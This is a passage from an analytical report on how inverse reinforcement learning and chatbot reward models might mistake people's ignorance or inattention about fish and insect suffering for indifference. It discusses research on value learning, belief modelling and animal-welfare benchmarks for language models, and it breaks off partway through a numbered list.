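This omission can hide even strong concern. A buyer with w = 5 who is certain that fish feel pain and has it fully in mind takes the stunned fish 95% of the time. The learner attributes these choices entirely to taste. An assistant that relied on this inference would keep buying stunned fish at this counter, so nobody would notice the error. But when choosing between two fish it knew tasted the same, it would buy the cheaper one, however that fish had died.

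The description can also be wrong about which options people had. A shop may stock stunned fish only some of the time, since most trout, carp, seabass and seabream from EU farms come from places that don't routinely stun. If the shop has stunned fish on 19% of days, the same caring buyer will buy it on 18% of trips, like the buyers in the example. A learner that assumes both fish were always on sale will treat every trip when stunned fish was out of stock as a refusal to buy it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites work by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan showing that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for this kind of inference.

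### Treating the state of the world as a choice

People can easily leave things out of a reward function by accident. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) proposes a way for a robot to fill in the gaps. In the paper's example, Alice tells her household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she has been taking care not to break it.

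To make the inference, the robot considers many possible reward functions, each with its own set of weights θ. For each one it works out how Alice would probably have behaved, and how likely that behavior was to produce the room it now sees:

p(s₀|θ) = Σ p(history|θ)

Here s₀ is the present state, and the sum runs over every history that ends in it. If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, many of her likely routes would have broken this one. An intact vase is therefore more probable if she does mind, so the robot gives broken vases a negative weight. It learns this from one snapshot, without seeing Alice move. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes such information as effectively free, since it exists wherever people have acted.

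Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds, with features they had written by hand and a Gaussian prior on the weights. It avoided the vase, and after seeing two apples in a basket it went on to harvest more. Two other results matter more for fish:

- In one world, Alice had used one of her two batteries to keep a toy train running. The robot inferred that she wanted the train to run and also that she didn't want batteries, because the two preferences explain the scene almost equally well.
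- In another, the vase stood far from any route that Alice would sensibly have taken. Its survival said nothing about her wishes, so the robot gave broken vases a weight near zero and walked through it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, and then avoided it.

Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* reasons that if Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it by now. By the same reasoning, if people wanted fish stunned, they would have stunned them by now, and crews mostly don't stun the wild fish they catch. The robot would probably treat landed fish like the apples in the basket, as something people want more of. It might treat the shrinking stock of live fish like the missing battery, as something used up to get what people want. It would infer that people give the suffering of fish a weight near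 zero, because they could have reduced it and didn't.

Assuming a longer history can make a learner more likely to read neglect as indifference. When Shah and colleagues had the robot assume that Alice had been acting for 100 steps, it took her two apples as a sign that she didn't care much about apples, since she could have picked many more. People have been fishing for thousands of years. By the same reasoning, each further year without stunning the fish is more evidence of indifference, even if for most of that time hardly anyone asked whether fish feel pain.

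The inference works for the vase because Alice controls the room and knows what happens when someone walks into a vase, but a shopper has almost no control over a fishery. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) makes the assumption explicit by treating the present state as one that people have in effect chosen from all possible states. Those include a world in which every boat has a stunner, but no shopper has ever been able to choose it. The present state came from many people with different aims, most of whom could change only their own small part of it.

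Wild insects are more like the distant vase. Hardly anyone has had a chance to help or spare most of them, so their condition is almost no evidence of what people want for them. A robot that treated this lack of evidence as a weight of zero would not try to avoid harming them. Shah and colleagues recognize a similar gap in their method. People want oxygen in the air, but the robot would not learn this because people didn't put it there.

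### How far a small error can spread

These assumptions are all misspecifications, meaning errors about the planner. Some misspecification is unavoidable, since a complete account of how people's preferences lead to their behavior would, as Skalse and Abate point out, answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. The important question is whether small errors in the planner cause only small errors in the inferred reward function.

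*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses two all-or-nothing tests: whether the learned reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and whether it ranks all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate's 2024 work on sensitivity instead measures how far apart the two rankings are, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the reward functions rank all policies in the same order, at 1 they rank them in opposite orders, and at about 0.5 the rankings are unrelated. Two reward functions picked at random are almost always about 0.5 apart.

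Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous planner, including the Boltzmann rule, can guarantee a good result when the observed behavior is even slightly off. However small the error, the learner could confuse some reward functions that have almost opposite rankings. For example, a buyer who takes the stunned fish on 501 of 1,000 trips behaves almost identically to one who takes it on 499, but the first slightly prefers the stunned fish and the second slightly prefers the standard one. Ignoring such weak preferences does not avoid the problem, because the theorem still holds when all the reward functions have the same overall size.

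They also prove that any error in the discount factor, or in the assumed probabilities of what follows each action, can lead to a learned reward function at least 0.5 away from the true one. The fish buyer's credence is a probability of this kind. Take a buyer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the standard fish suffered, and compare two reward functions:

| Reward function | If the fish suffered | If it did not | Average at 10% | Average at 11% |
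|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds suffering | −5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.55 |
| Enjoys suffering | +85 | −10 | −0.5 | +0.45 |

At a credence of 10%, both make the standard fish half a unit worse before counting the price, so they predict the same sales. At 11%, they differ on which fish is better. So a learner whose estimate of the buyer's credence is off by one percentage point can get the sign of the buyer's preference wrong.

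Nobody would seriously propose the second function. If the learner considers only reward functions that give some weight to suffering and none to its absence, the error is much smaller. A learner that assumes 11% instead of 10% then infers w ≈ 4.5 instead of 5. Skalse and Abate suggest that a restriction like this might avoid their worst cases, but only if the true reward function is still in the set. The long 2024 paper also cites experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong planners could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrank as the planners became more accurate.

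So for fish, ordinary large errors are probably a bigger worry than the extreme sensitivity in the theorems. If a learner assumes that everyone is certain of fish pain, when a buyer puts it at 10%, it infers w = 0.5 instead of w = 5. For an assistant that takes fish pain as certain, the stunned fish is then 1.5 units worse than the other fish instead of 3 units better. With only two fish to choose from, these rankings are opposite, which gives a distance of 1.

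### Reward models and language models

The most widely used learners of this kind are the reward models that companies use to train chatbots. Workers compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a program learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their picks:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the fish buyer's choice rule with β = 1. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well.

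Suppose a user asks how to kill a trout, and one of two answers adds instructions for knocking it out first. Raters find the extra steps tedious and pick that answer 18% of the time. The reward model learns to score it 1.5 points lower than the other, whether the raters didn't care about trout, doubted that trout feel pain, or were thinking about the length of the answer. The reward model's formula has no term for raters' beliefs or attention, and it treats mistakes about an animal's death the same way as mistakes about a comma. The chatbot has also already learned from an enormous amount of text written by people, including recipes that never mention how the fish died.

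Researchers have begun to test how the resulting models treat animals. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used a language model to help write 1,003 everyday statements, such as a remark about durable boots made of buffalo hide. They asked 17 language models whether each statement was speciesist, meaning that it discriminates against an animal because of its species, and whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong.

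The verdicts varied a lot by animal and use. Models condemned 69% of the statements about rabbits and 27% of those about sheep, the highest and lowest rates for any species. They condemned 49% of statements about fur, 38% about hunting, 30% about leather and 28% about meat. This pattern roughly follows Western custom. Newer models were not reliably more critical; three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements.

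In a smaller test, Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models went along with the sentence 59% of the time on average when it was about pigs, cows or chickens, but refused 95% of the time when it was about cats, dogs or dolphins.

They conclude that the models' problem is "evaluative rather than epistemic", because the models recognize speciesism and still judge it acceptable. In this report's terms, that would be a low w, not a low b. But recognizing a speciesist remark only requires knowing what "speciesist" means. A model could correctly label a remark about fishing as speciesist and still judge it acceptable because it gives low credence to fish pain.

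Another experiment by Jotautaitė and colleagues comes closer to holding beliefs fixed. They told seven models that a human and a chimpanzee were both dying, that the two had the same cognitive capacities, and that there was medicine for only one. All seven showed no preference, whereas people in an earlier study favored the human. Without such information, the models nearly always saved one human on a sinking boat over up to a hundred dogs or pigs on another. This suggests that assumptions about animals' minds partly explain how the models rank them. But the researchers acknowledge that mentioning cognitive capacity may simply have prompted the models to use it, and the experiment did not include fish.

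AnimalHarmBench covers fish and insects more directly. Its second version, which its developer Sentient Futures describes as a test of moral reasoning about animals, has 26 questions and 13 scoring criteria. One question asks whether fish feel pain, which is close to asking for b. Another asks for help with a business proposal for a cricket protein bar without mentioning welfare, so it tests whether the model raises it, which is closer to m. One criterion, moral consideration, is closer to w. An overall score mixes the three, much as a sales record does, but comparing answers to individual questions could partly separate them.

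It is also uncertain how well the scores track harm. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* sets up five test conditions to check whether higher scores on the second version, now called ANIMA, correspond to lower risk to animals. Other tests examine how models behave under pressure or when acting for a user. MANTA, which its developer describes in *How can we increase consideration for animal welfare in AI*, tests models in conversations of two to four turns, with increasing pressure to ignore animals.

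*Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight* reports a test in which models choose bookings for a customer. Picking at random would avoid the harmful options 65% of the time. A model can score below that without being indifferent to animals, because the designers wrote the harmful option to match the customer's request best, and the model may just have done as the customer asked. The raters who trained it may not have been indifferent either, if they preferred answers that help the user without a lecture.

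Even a perfect measurement of a model's attitudes would not show why its raters chose as they did. Raters at one company might care little about fish, raters at a second might doubt that fish feel pain, and raters at a third might never consider the question. If all three groups make the same comparisons, the companies will train the same reward model and the same chatbot, which will get the same score on every test.

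## Which assumptions lead it to read neglect as ignorance or inattention?

The assumptions so far lead the learner to infer indifference because they rule out the buyer being wrong or distracted. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the modeler leaves out. The natural remedy is to model beliefs and attention in the planner and estimate them together with the reward function. But the learner can then attribute an indifferent person's neglect to ignorance and wrongly infer that the person cares about the suffering.

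### Letting the person be mistaken

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A learner that treats all mistakes as random noise may predict this person's smoking very well and still get their values wrong. So Evans and colleagues built a learner that considers particular kinds of mistake. It describes a person by five things:

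θ = (p(s), U, Y, k, α)

- p(s) is what the person believes, as a probability for each possible state of the world.
- U is the utility function, which here means the same as the reward function.
- Y is the person's type, which says whether they discount the future and, if so, whether they foresee their own temptations.
- k sets how steeply they discount.
- α sets how closely their choices follow value, like β in the fish example.

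A reward that is d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 when day 30 comes. A "Naive" person doesn't foresee this switch, while a "Sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

The learner starts with a prior over all five components and updates it on the person's actions:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) · P(θ)

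The result is a joint posterior, which gives a probability for each combination of beliefs, values and biases. Evans and colleagues treated these components as independent in the prior and gave each a uniform distribution over a fixed range.

They tried this on a small grid of streets with a Vegetarian Cafe, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a Donut Store. Someone who takes the short route toward the cafe but ends up in a Donut Store is probably Naive. Someone who reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donuts is probably Sophisticated. But the longer route also passes the Noodle Shop. If it is closed, the person may have wanted noodles, not known it was closed, and settled for the cafe.

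In another example, the learner observes one person eat donuts on two trips and go to the cafe on a third. A learner that models errors only as random noise infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the cafe trip as a fluke. Evans and colleagues' learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe, because temptation can explain the donuts and the person took a detour around them on the way to the cafe. This probability rises if the prior makes very random behavior less likely.

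Evans and colleagues then checked whether people draw similar conclusions:

- They told 120 people that the person on the map knew all the facts, and showed them two earlier trips to the cafe. Asked to rate several explanations from 1 to 3, people gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for the short route and avoiding temptation for the long one.
- They gave other people no such background and asked them to write their own explanations, 31 for the short route and 40 for the long one. People and the model agreed on the top three of four kinds of explanation, and both favored false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation.
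- They showed 50 people the three trips. Of these, 54% thought that the person preferred the cafe, close to the model's 59%. The margin of error was 7 points either way, so people may have been evenly split.

These experiments show that the learner reasons somewhat as people do, but not that it is right about anyone's values, since the person on the map was invented. Evans and colleagues argue that people are good at understanding each other in simple, familiar situations, but they list finding a better standard as a priority. This need is greater for fish, since a judge who doubts that fish feel pain, or who never thinks about it, is unlikely to suggest that a shopper bought the standard fish because they didn't know it had suffered.

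### What a closed shop hides

The Noodle Shop example also shows when this kind of inference fails. The walk toward the shop is evidence that the person likes noodles if they were sure it was open. But if they thought it was closed, they would have taken the same route whether they loved noodles or hated them, so the value of the shop has no effect on the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed actions given a particular θ.

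A false belief can reveal a desire or hide it. People who wrongly think that a shop is open walk to it, which shows an observer what they want. If they wrongly think it is closed, they stay away, and the observer can't tell what they would have ordered. Similarly, the behavior of someone who wrongly thinks that fish feel nothing doesn't show whether they would care about fish suffering if they knew about it.

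Suppose the learner takes the buyer's credence b to be zero. The advantage of the stunned fish is then

D = w·0·m − 2 = −2

whatever the value of w. The learner has to put the 18% of purchases down to noise, with β at 0.75, and they fit w = 0, w = 5 and w = 500 equally well. They also fit w = −5, a buyer who would pay to have the fish suffer if they thought it could. As long as the prior treats w and b as independent, the learner ends up with exactly the beliefs about w that it started with. To call this buyer "ignorant but caring" is to report the prior.

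A credence just above zero leaves only weak evidence. The next table shows how precisely 1,000 shopping trips would determine the weight, with β and m fixed at 1.

| Assumed credence b | Inferred weight w | Typical error in w |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 8 |

Dividing by a small credence magnifies both chance variation in the sales and mistakes about the credence itself. Few people could say whether they put the chance that an insect feels pain at 1% or 2%, but the inferred weight is twice as large at 1% as at 2%.

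In practice a learner would let b vary and average over the possibilities, as Evans and colleagues do. Applied to the fish buyer, their flat priors have an odd effect. Let w be anything from 0 to 10, keep β at 1, and suppose there are enough sales to fix the product at 0.5. We can then ask how likely it is that w is more than 2, which would mean that the buyer would pay the surcharge if certain of fish pain and fully attentive. If j other factors can each take any value from 0 to 1, the answer is

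1 − (ln 4 / ln 20)^j

Here 4 is 2 divided by the product and 20 is the upper limit of w divided by the product.

| What can vary besides w | Chance that w > 2, if w can reach 10 | Chance that w > 2, if w can reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Credence | 54% | 74% |
| Credence and attention | 79% | 93% |
| Credence, attention and trust in the label | 90% | 98% |

The buyer does the same thing in every row. Each new factor is another possible excuse for not buying the stunned fish, and the learner infers a larger weight to compensate. With flat priors, every excuse that designers add to the planner makes people look kinder, though the designers may think they are only adding neutral, realistic detail. The upper limit on w also matters a great deal, and designers can't determine it from the sales records.

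### Learning beliefs from tasks with a known goal

A learner needs more than the behavior it is trying to explain to separate beliefs from values. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) have the learner first observe people doing tasks whose goal is already known. It assumes that people act sensibly given what they believe their actions will do, and looks for the beliefs that make the observed actions sensible. It then uses those beliefs to infer what the same people want in new tasks. Economists later used the same idea to study tennis servers, whose goal is surely to win.

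Reddy and colleagues simulated a user who moves around a grid of 49 squares with four keys. They scrambled the keys, so that "left" might move the user down, but the user acts as if the keys worked normally. A learner that assumes the user knows what the keys do gets the user's goals wrong. Their learner first worked out the user's beliefs about the keys from tasks with known targets, and then inferred the rewards accurately.

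Even with known goals, many sets of beliefs can explain the same actions. If the learner sees only one task, it can suppose that the user believes every key leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues used two constraints to rule this out:

- They had the user reach many different targets. One set of beliefs then had to make sense of all the attempts, and accuracy rose with the number of tasks.
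- They limited the user's beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce. This helped when the keys were scrambled in the same way everywhere, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied from square to square.

They also compared their learner with one that estimated beliefs and rewards together. The joint learner did better than chance but much worse than theirs, which they connect to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result.

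Finally, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and their play made more sense for a slower version of the game. When a program used beliefs inferred from their play to translate their commands into what they seemed to be trying to do, they landed more often and crashed less. Nobody could check the players' beliefs directly, but the program could hardly have helped so much if the inferred beliefs had been badly wrong.

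For fish, the equivalent would be a task with a known goal whose success depends on whether fish feel pain. One could pay workers on a fish farm a bonus for each fish that dies without pain, and see how they choose to kill the fish. But someone would have to decide which deaths were painless, and the workers would act on their beliefs about how that person would judge. Lunar Lander doesn't have this problem because the player can see the crash.

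Reddy and colleagues note that people may know how the world works and still plan with a simplified picture, because the full one takes too much effort. The "beliefs" that the learner recovers would then include some inattention. Even if we knew the fish buyer's w, we could recover only the product b·m from the sales records, not how much of the shortfall came from doubt and how much from distraction.

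When beliefs and values affect behavior in different ways, a learner can sometimes estimate both at once. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears out of sight, and presses a button to open them. From 5,000 time steps, their method roughly recovered both the animal's beliefs about the food and how much it disliked pressing the button. The estimates overstated both its optimism about finding food and its dislike of pressing the button, but these errors offset each other, so the estimated animal behaved almost exactly like the original. Wu and colleagues expect more data to shrink such errors. That is reasonable for their animal, because its beliefs change after every visit to a box, but more data would not separate the fish buyer's b and w, which always appear as a product.

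Designers can also constrain beliefs through the prior. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate rewards and beliefs together, with a setting for how accurate they expect the person's beliefs about the world to be. They found that the resulting policies were more robust when they assumed high accuracy. In the fish case, assuming high accuracy pulls the buyer's credence toward the designers' own, which restores rational expectations and, if the designers are confident that fish feel pain, leads to a low w. Assuming low accuracy allows for the possibility that the buyer is ignorant and has a high w.

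An inverse reinforcement learner may assume that people's beliefs become accurate with experience, so that their later choices show what they really want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who is still learning and assumes that the person improves, for example by converging on the best Boltzmann-rational policy. It proves guarantees for some methods under such assumptions and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. But fish buyers get no feedback that would correct their beliefs about fish. A learner that expected them to improve would take thirty years of unchanged shopping as a settled preference, even though a buyer who started out wrong about fish would have had no reason to change.

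### Forgetting the keys

Inattention has been studied less than false belief. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) come closest to studying it in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, which models people who plan only a few steps ahead and may lock themselves out because they forget their keys. In their first experiment, people watched a character in a maze try to reach one of three gems, some behind locked doors. In one case, the character unlocked the first door to the red gem without collecting the other keys it would need, and got stuck.

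The 18 people in the analysis saw that the character wanted the red gem as soon as it opened that door. The model of Alanqary and colleagues gave the same result, and its estimates across all the mazes correlated with people's judgments at 0.87 (1 would be perfect agreement). The usual Boltzmann model instead gave more weight to the yellow gem, since wasting the key would make no sense for a character who wanted the red one. In a second experiment, a character stacked lettered blocks to spell "paer" before correcting it to "pear". People recognized "pear" once all four letters were stacked, even in the wrong order, but the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as more likely because it took fewer moves from there.

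In both cases, the Boltzmann model interprets a failure to think ahead as a different goal, much as a learner might interpret a buyer's distraction as indifference. The richer model does better because the character's actions give evidence of its mistakes. The character heads toward the red gem before getting stuck, and it goes back to fix the spelling. The richer model also starts with a short list of possible goals, three gems or five words, so it doesn't have to infer whether the character wants anything at all.

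A sales record contains only the final purchase. Shop cameras might show more, such as a buyer who puts the standard fish in the basket, stops, and swaps it for the stunned one. Enough of these swaps would be evidence that buyers care but forget. But neither buyers who never think of the fish nor buyers who don't care would swap, so we couldn't tell them apart this way.

### Crediting raters with what they believed

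The same problem arises for the people who rate a chatbot's answers. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judging it by video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we know they thought the hand had grasped it, we can conclude they value grasping, and reward grasping instead of what the hand did.

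Lang and Forré describe each outcome by a list of features, each present to some degree. In their theory,

rater's score = Σ (degree to which the rater believes the feature is present) × (weight)

true value = Σ (degree to which the feature is present) × (weight)

Both sums use the same weights, so a learner that knows what the rater believed can infer the weights from the scores and then calculate the true value. It still cannot detect a change in the weights that alters some true value without altering any score.

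One of their examples closely resembles the fish. A rater judges pieces of computer code by four features, one of which is whether the code has a security hole. One piece has a hole that the rater doesn't notice. The rater therefore believes this feature is zero in every piece, so its weight never affects a score. The learner may even end up with a reward function that favors security holes, which would still fit the rater's scores. If the rater also spots a hole in another piece of code, the ambiguity disappears, even though they still miss the first one.

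In general, the learner can find out how bad a rater thinks a feature is only if the rater sometimes believes it is present. This condition is easier to meet than requiring raters to be right about everything. Raters who see nothing wrong with killing trout in ice slurry may still believe that a fish gasping on a deck is suffering. The learner could then use their scores for the gasping fish to estimate the weight they give to suffering, and apply that weight to the trout.

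The learner must know how strongly evaluators believe that an animal can suffer, because the same score implies ten times the weight at a credence of 10% as at certainty. Lang and Forré suggest getting these beliefs from a language model, perhaps by telling it to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. For fish, the language model would have to reproduce people's degree of doubt about whether trout can suffer, and an error of a few percentage points would matter.

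Their theory also allows for prior knowledge about how the weights relate. If we knew that suffering in a pig and suffering in a fish had the same weight, we could work out the weight for fish from raters' reactions to pigs. But as with purchases of pork, that assumes much of what we are trying to find out.

Some direct evidence indicates that raters' beliefs affect their ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that priming people about an AI agent's capabilities changed both their beliefs and the behavior they preferred. The study did not concern animals, but it supports including beliefs in the model.

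### Is ignored suffering like lava?

A learner can also treat a missing value as unknown without working out what the person believes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot, Rob. She expects him to meet only dirt and grass, so her function rewards reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. When Rob meets lava, the function gives it no penalty, and a robot that took the function literally would drive into it.

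Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have Rob treat the function as evidence of what Alice wants. He assumes that she probably chose one that works well in the setting she had in mind:

P(function she wrote | her true weights) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior it leads to in that setting)

The setting had no lava, so a reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have led to the same behavior there as one with no penalty. Rob therefore learns nothing about lava from the reward function she wrote. The weight on lava is unknown rather than zero, and how large it might be depends on the prior.

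To act on this uncertainty, Rob takes a sample of weights that fit the evidence and picks the route with the best worst-case score across them. Some of the sampled weights penalize lava heavily, so he goes around it. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way drove into lava less often than literal ones. The method worked even when the robot received only raw sensor readings and had no label for lava, though it worked less well when a program had first sorted every patch of ground into dirt, grass or target.

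If fish suffering is like lava, a learner should treat people's silence about it as no evidence either way. An objection to this comparison is that the fish were there all along. If Alice had tested Rob on a map full of lava and let him drive through it, he could reasonably have concluded that she didn't mind. By the same reasoning, the method of Shah and colleagues would infer indifference from how people treat fish.

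But the relevant setting should be the one Alice had in mind. If her test map had contained lava that looked to her like dirt, letting Rob cross it would show only that she didn't mind dirt. A shopper who is sure that fish feel nothing has in effect been choosing on a map without fish suffering, so the lava comparison works for that shopper. It fails for a shopper who knows that fish suffer and has this in mind, and it works partly for one whose credence that fish suffer is 0.1. So the learner needs b and m to determine how far to treat the suffering as lava, although it was supposed to work without them.

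Rob also has a cue that the learner lacks, because lava gives sensor readings unlike anything in training. A trout that suffocates today looks the same to a sensor as one that suffocated last year, and a program that classifies both as "fish" would never flag either as new. Insect farming is a better match for lava because most shoppers have never faced a choice about it, so their past behavior comes from a setting without it.

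Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the cautious planner would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava, and they expect that robots will need to ask their designers questions. They also found that the worst case depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point. To see how with the fish buyer, suppose that the fish certainly suffers and that w could be anything from 0 to 10.

| How the designers write the feature | Worst case, standard fish | Worst case, stunned fish | Cautious choice |
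|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering is a cost of w | −10 | −2 | Stunned |
| Avoiding suffering is a benefit of w | 0 | −2 | Standard |

Both rows describe the same two fish and the same possible values, and in each the stunned fish is better by w − 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several zero points and got the best results on their maps with the average features from the training setting. This buyer usually takes the standard fish, so that zero point would favor it. So treating a weight as unknown doesn't guarantee that the learner will protect the fish.

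### Hidden concern for anything

If neglect is compatible with hidden concern for fish, it is also compatible with hidden concern for lettuces. Shoppers believe that lettuces feel nothing, so they would buy the same things whether or not they would pay a fortune to spare a lettuce that could suffer. The data therefore give a learner with a wide prior no reason to rule out that concern.

In this case the learner's own estimate of the chance that a lettuce feels pain limits the damage. If its designers set that chance at one in a thousand, a weight of 5 adds only 0.005 units to the value of sparing a lettuce. Attributing ignorance to a person changes what an assistant does only where the assistant's estimate of the facts differs from the person's.

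The inattention explanation has no such limit. The fish in the shop came in a blue crate. Shoppers don't think about the crate, so m is zero, and their purchases are consistent with a willingness to pay 5 units to avoid blue crates if they did think about them. Checking the facts can't rule this out, because shoppers aren't wrong about any of them. A learner that attributes all neglect to inattention could excuse almost any purchase this way.

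A learner needs a prior on which people are more likely to care about suffering than about crate color if it is to prefer the hypothesis about suffering. The law offers some evidence for such a prior, since European law requires slaughterhouses to stun cattle and pigs, while no law regulates the color of crates to suit shoppers' preferences. This makes it plausible that people mind suffering, but it doesn't show that this buyer minds it in fish. Reminding buyers about the fish, or telling them the evidence about pain, would test more directly whether inattention or ignorance explains their neglect.

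### Who decides that a belief is false?

A learner can also classify a belief as false only if someone has specified what is true. Anyone can try the door of the Noodle Shop and find it closed, and the real physics of Lunar Lander is in the game's code. There is no comparable way to check whether fish feel pain, so the designers have to use their own credence in place of the truth.

Suppose the buyer's credence that fish feel pain is 0.1 and, at full attention, their w is 5. One company builds an assistant with a credence of 0.9, and another builds one with a credence of 0.2. Each assistant values the stunned fish by combining the inferred weight with its own credence. The results depend on whether the assistant knows that the buyer disagrees with it.

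| Assistant's credence | Inferred w if it assumes the buyer agrees | Value of stunned fish | Inferred w if it knows the buyer is at 0.1 | Value of stunned fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.56 | −1.5 | 5 | +2.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 5 | −1 |

If each assistant assumes that the buyer shares its credence, the two infer different weights but both buy the standard fish, as the buyer usually does. Each divides by its credence to get the weight, then multiplies by the same credence to get the value, so the credence cancels out. An assistant that makes this assumption can never find that the buyer is mistaken about fish.

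Once the two assistants know the buyer's credence, they agree about what the buyer values but disagree about what to buy. The assistant with a credence of 0.9 treats the usual purchase as a mistake and pays the surcharge. The assistant with a credence of 0.2 also thinks the buyer underestimates fish, by half, but the correction is too small to change the purchase. For this buyer, the purchase changes at a credence of 0.4, where w times the credence equals the surcharge. The same buyer's neglect can therefore count as an error large enough to change the purchase or not, depending on which company sold them the assistant.

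*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI systems should at least not worsen the factual errors behind people's preferences, and measures error against "an appropriate evidential standard". For forecasts it suggests the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The buyer, who gives a probability of 0.1 that fish feel pain, would score 0.81 if they do and 0.01 if they don't. The assistant, who gives 0.9, would score 0.01 if they do and 0.81 if they don't. But nobody will observe whether fish feel pain, so we can't use the score to tell which of them is closer to the truth.

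Designers can still appeal to evidence, which for fish goes well beyond reflexes. That evidence seems enough to say that 0.1 is too low, and probably enough to defend a figure above 0.4, which is all the assistant needs for this buyer. A figure of 0.9 is harder to defend. The *New York Declaration* commits its signatories only to a realistic possibility that fish are conscious, which the buyer could accept without changing their mind, and the researchers whom Zipple and colleagues surveyed were only moderately confident about fish emotions.

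For insects, the standard for judging a buyer's beliefs is in doubt. The best evidence concerns adults, while farms mostly kill larvae. Careful people could put the chance that a larva feels pain at 0.1 or at 0.5. A buyer with a weight of 5 would pay a surcharge of 2 at the higher figure but not at the lower one. An assistant that treated this buyer's neglect of insects as a factual error and overrode it would be relying on a fact that its designers can't yet establish.

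## Does behavior after people are informed separate the readings?

A learner can infer only the product w·b·m from sales records, but an experimenter can change one of the three factors and observe the effect on sales. Evidence that fish feel pain should raise b, and a reminder at the counter should raise m. Suppose the evidence raises the credence of anyone who doubts fish pain to 0.9, the reminder brings the suffering fully to mind, and neither changes w. The table shows how often each buyer then chooses the stunned fish. The last row adds a buyer who is partly doubtful and partly distracted, with w = 5 and both b and m at about 0.32.

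| Buyer | Before | After evidence | After a reminder | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little concern | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Factual ignorance | 18% | 92% | 18% | 92% |
| Inattention | 18% | 18% | 95% | 95% |
| Some of each | 18% | 36% | 40% | 92% |

The first three buyers were indistinguishable at every price, but two experiments now distinguish them. The fourth buyer cares as much as the second and third, but either experiment alone has only a modest effect on this buyer, so it is worth trying both together.

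In practice it is hard to change one factor at a time. A leaflet about fish pain, handed out at the counter, also reminds people of the fish. It would produce the last column, which separates buyers who care from those who don't, but doesn't separate the ignorant from the inattentive. An experimenter could separate those two by giving people the evidence well before they shop and using reminders that contain no new facts.

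### A robot that asks about the laptop

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, use reminders to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. People guide the arm by hand, trying to keep the cup upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and anyone nearby. It is hard to do all of this at once, so a teacher who concentrates on the cup may not control how close it passes to the laptop. The demonstrations don't show whether the laptop is unimportant or the teacher was busy with the cup.

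The usual Boltzmann model has one β for everything the teacher does. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(movement) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ·θᵢ·φᵢ)

Here φᵢ measures feature i of the movement (such as its distance from the laptop), θᵢ is the weight the teacher gives that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently the teacher attends to it. βᵢ and θᵢ appear in the model only as a product, like m and w in the fish example, so if βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits equally well.

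The robot deals with this in four steps:

1. It measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People who are controlling the distance to the laptop keep it fairly steady, so a wide spread suggests that they weren't controlling it.
2. It works out which set of features the teacher most probably neglected, by comparing the spreads with those of simulated teachers who did or didn't pursue each feature.
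3. It tells the teacher which feature it is unsure how to handle, and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.
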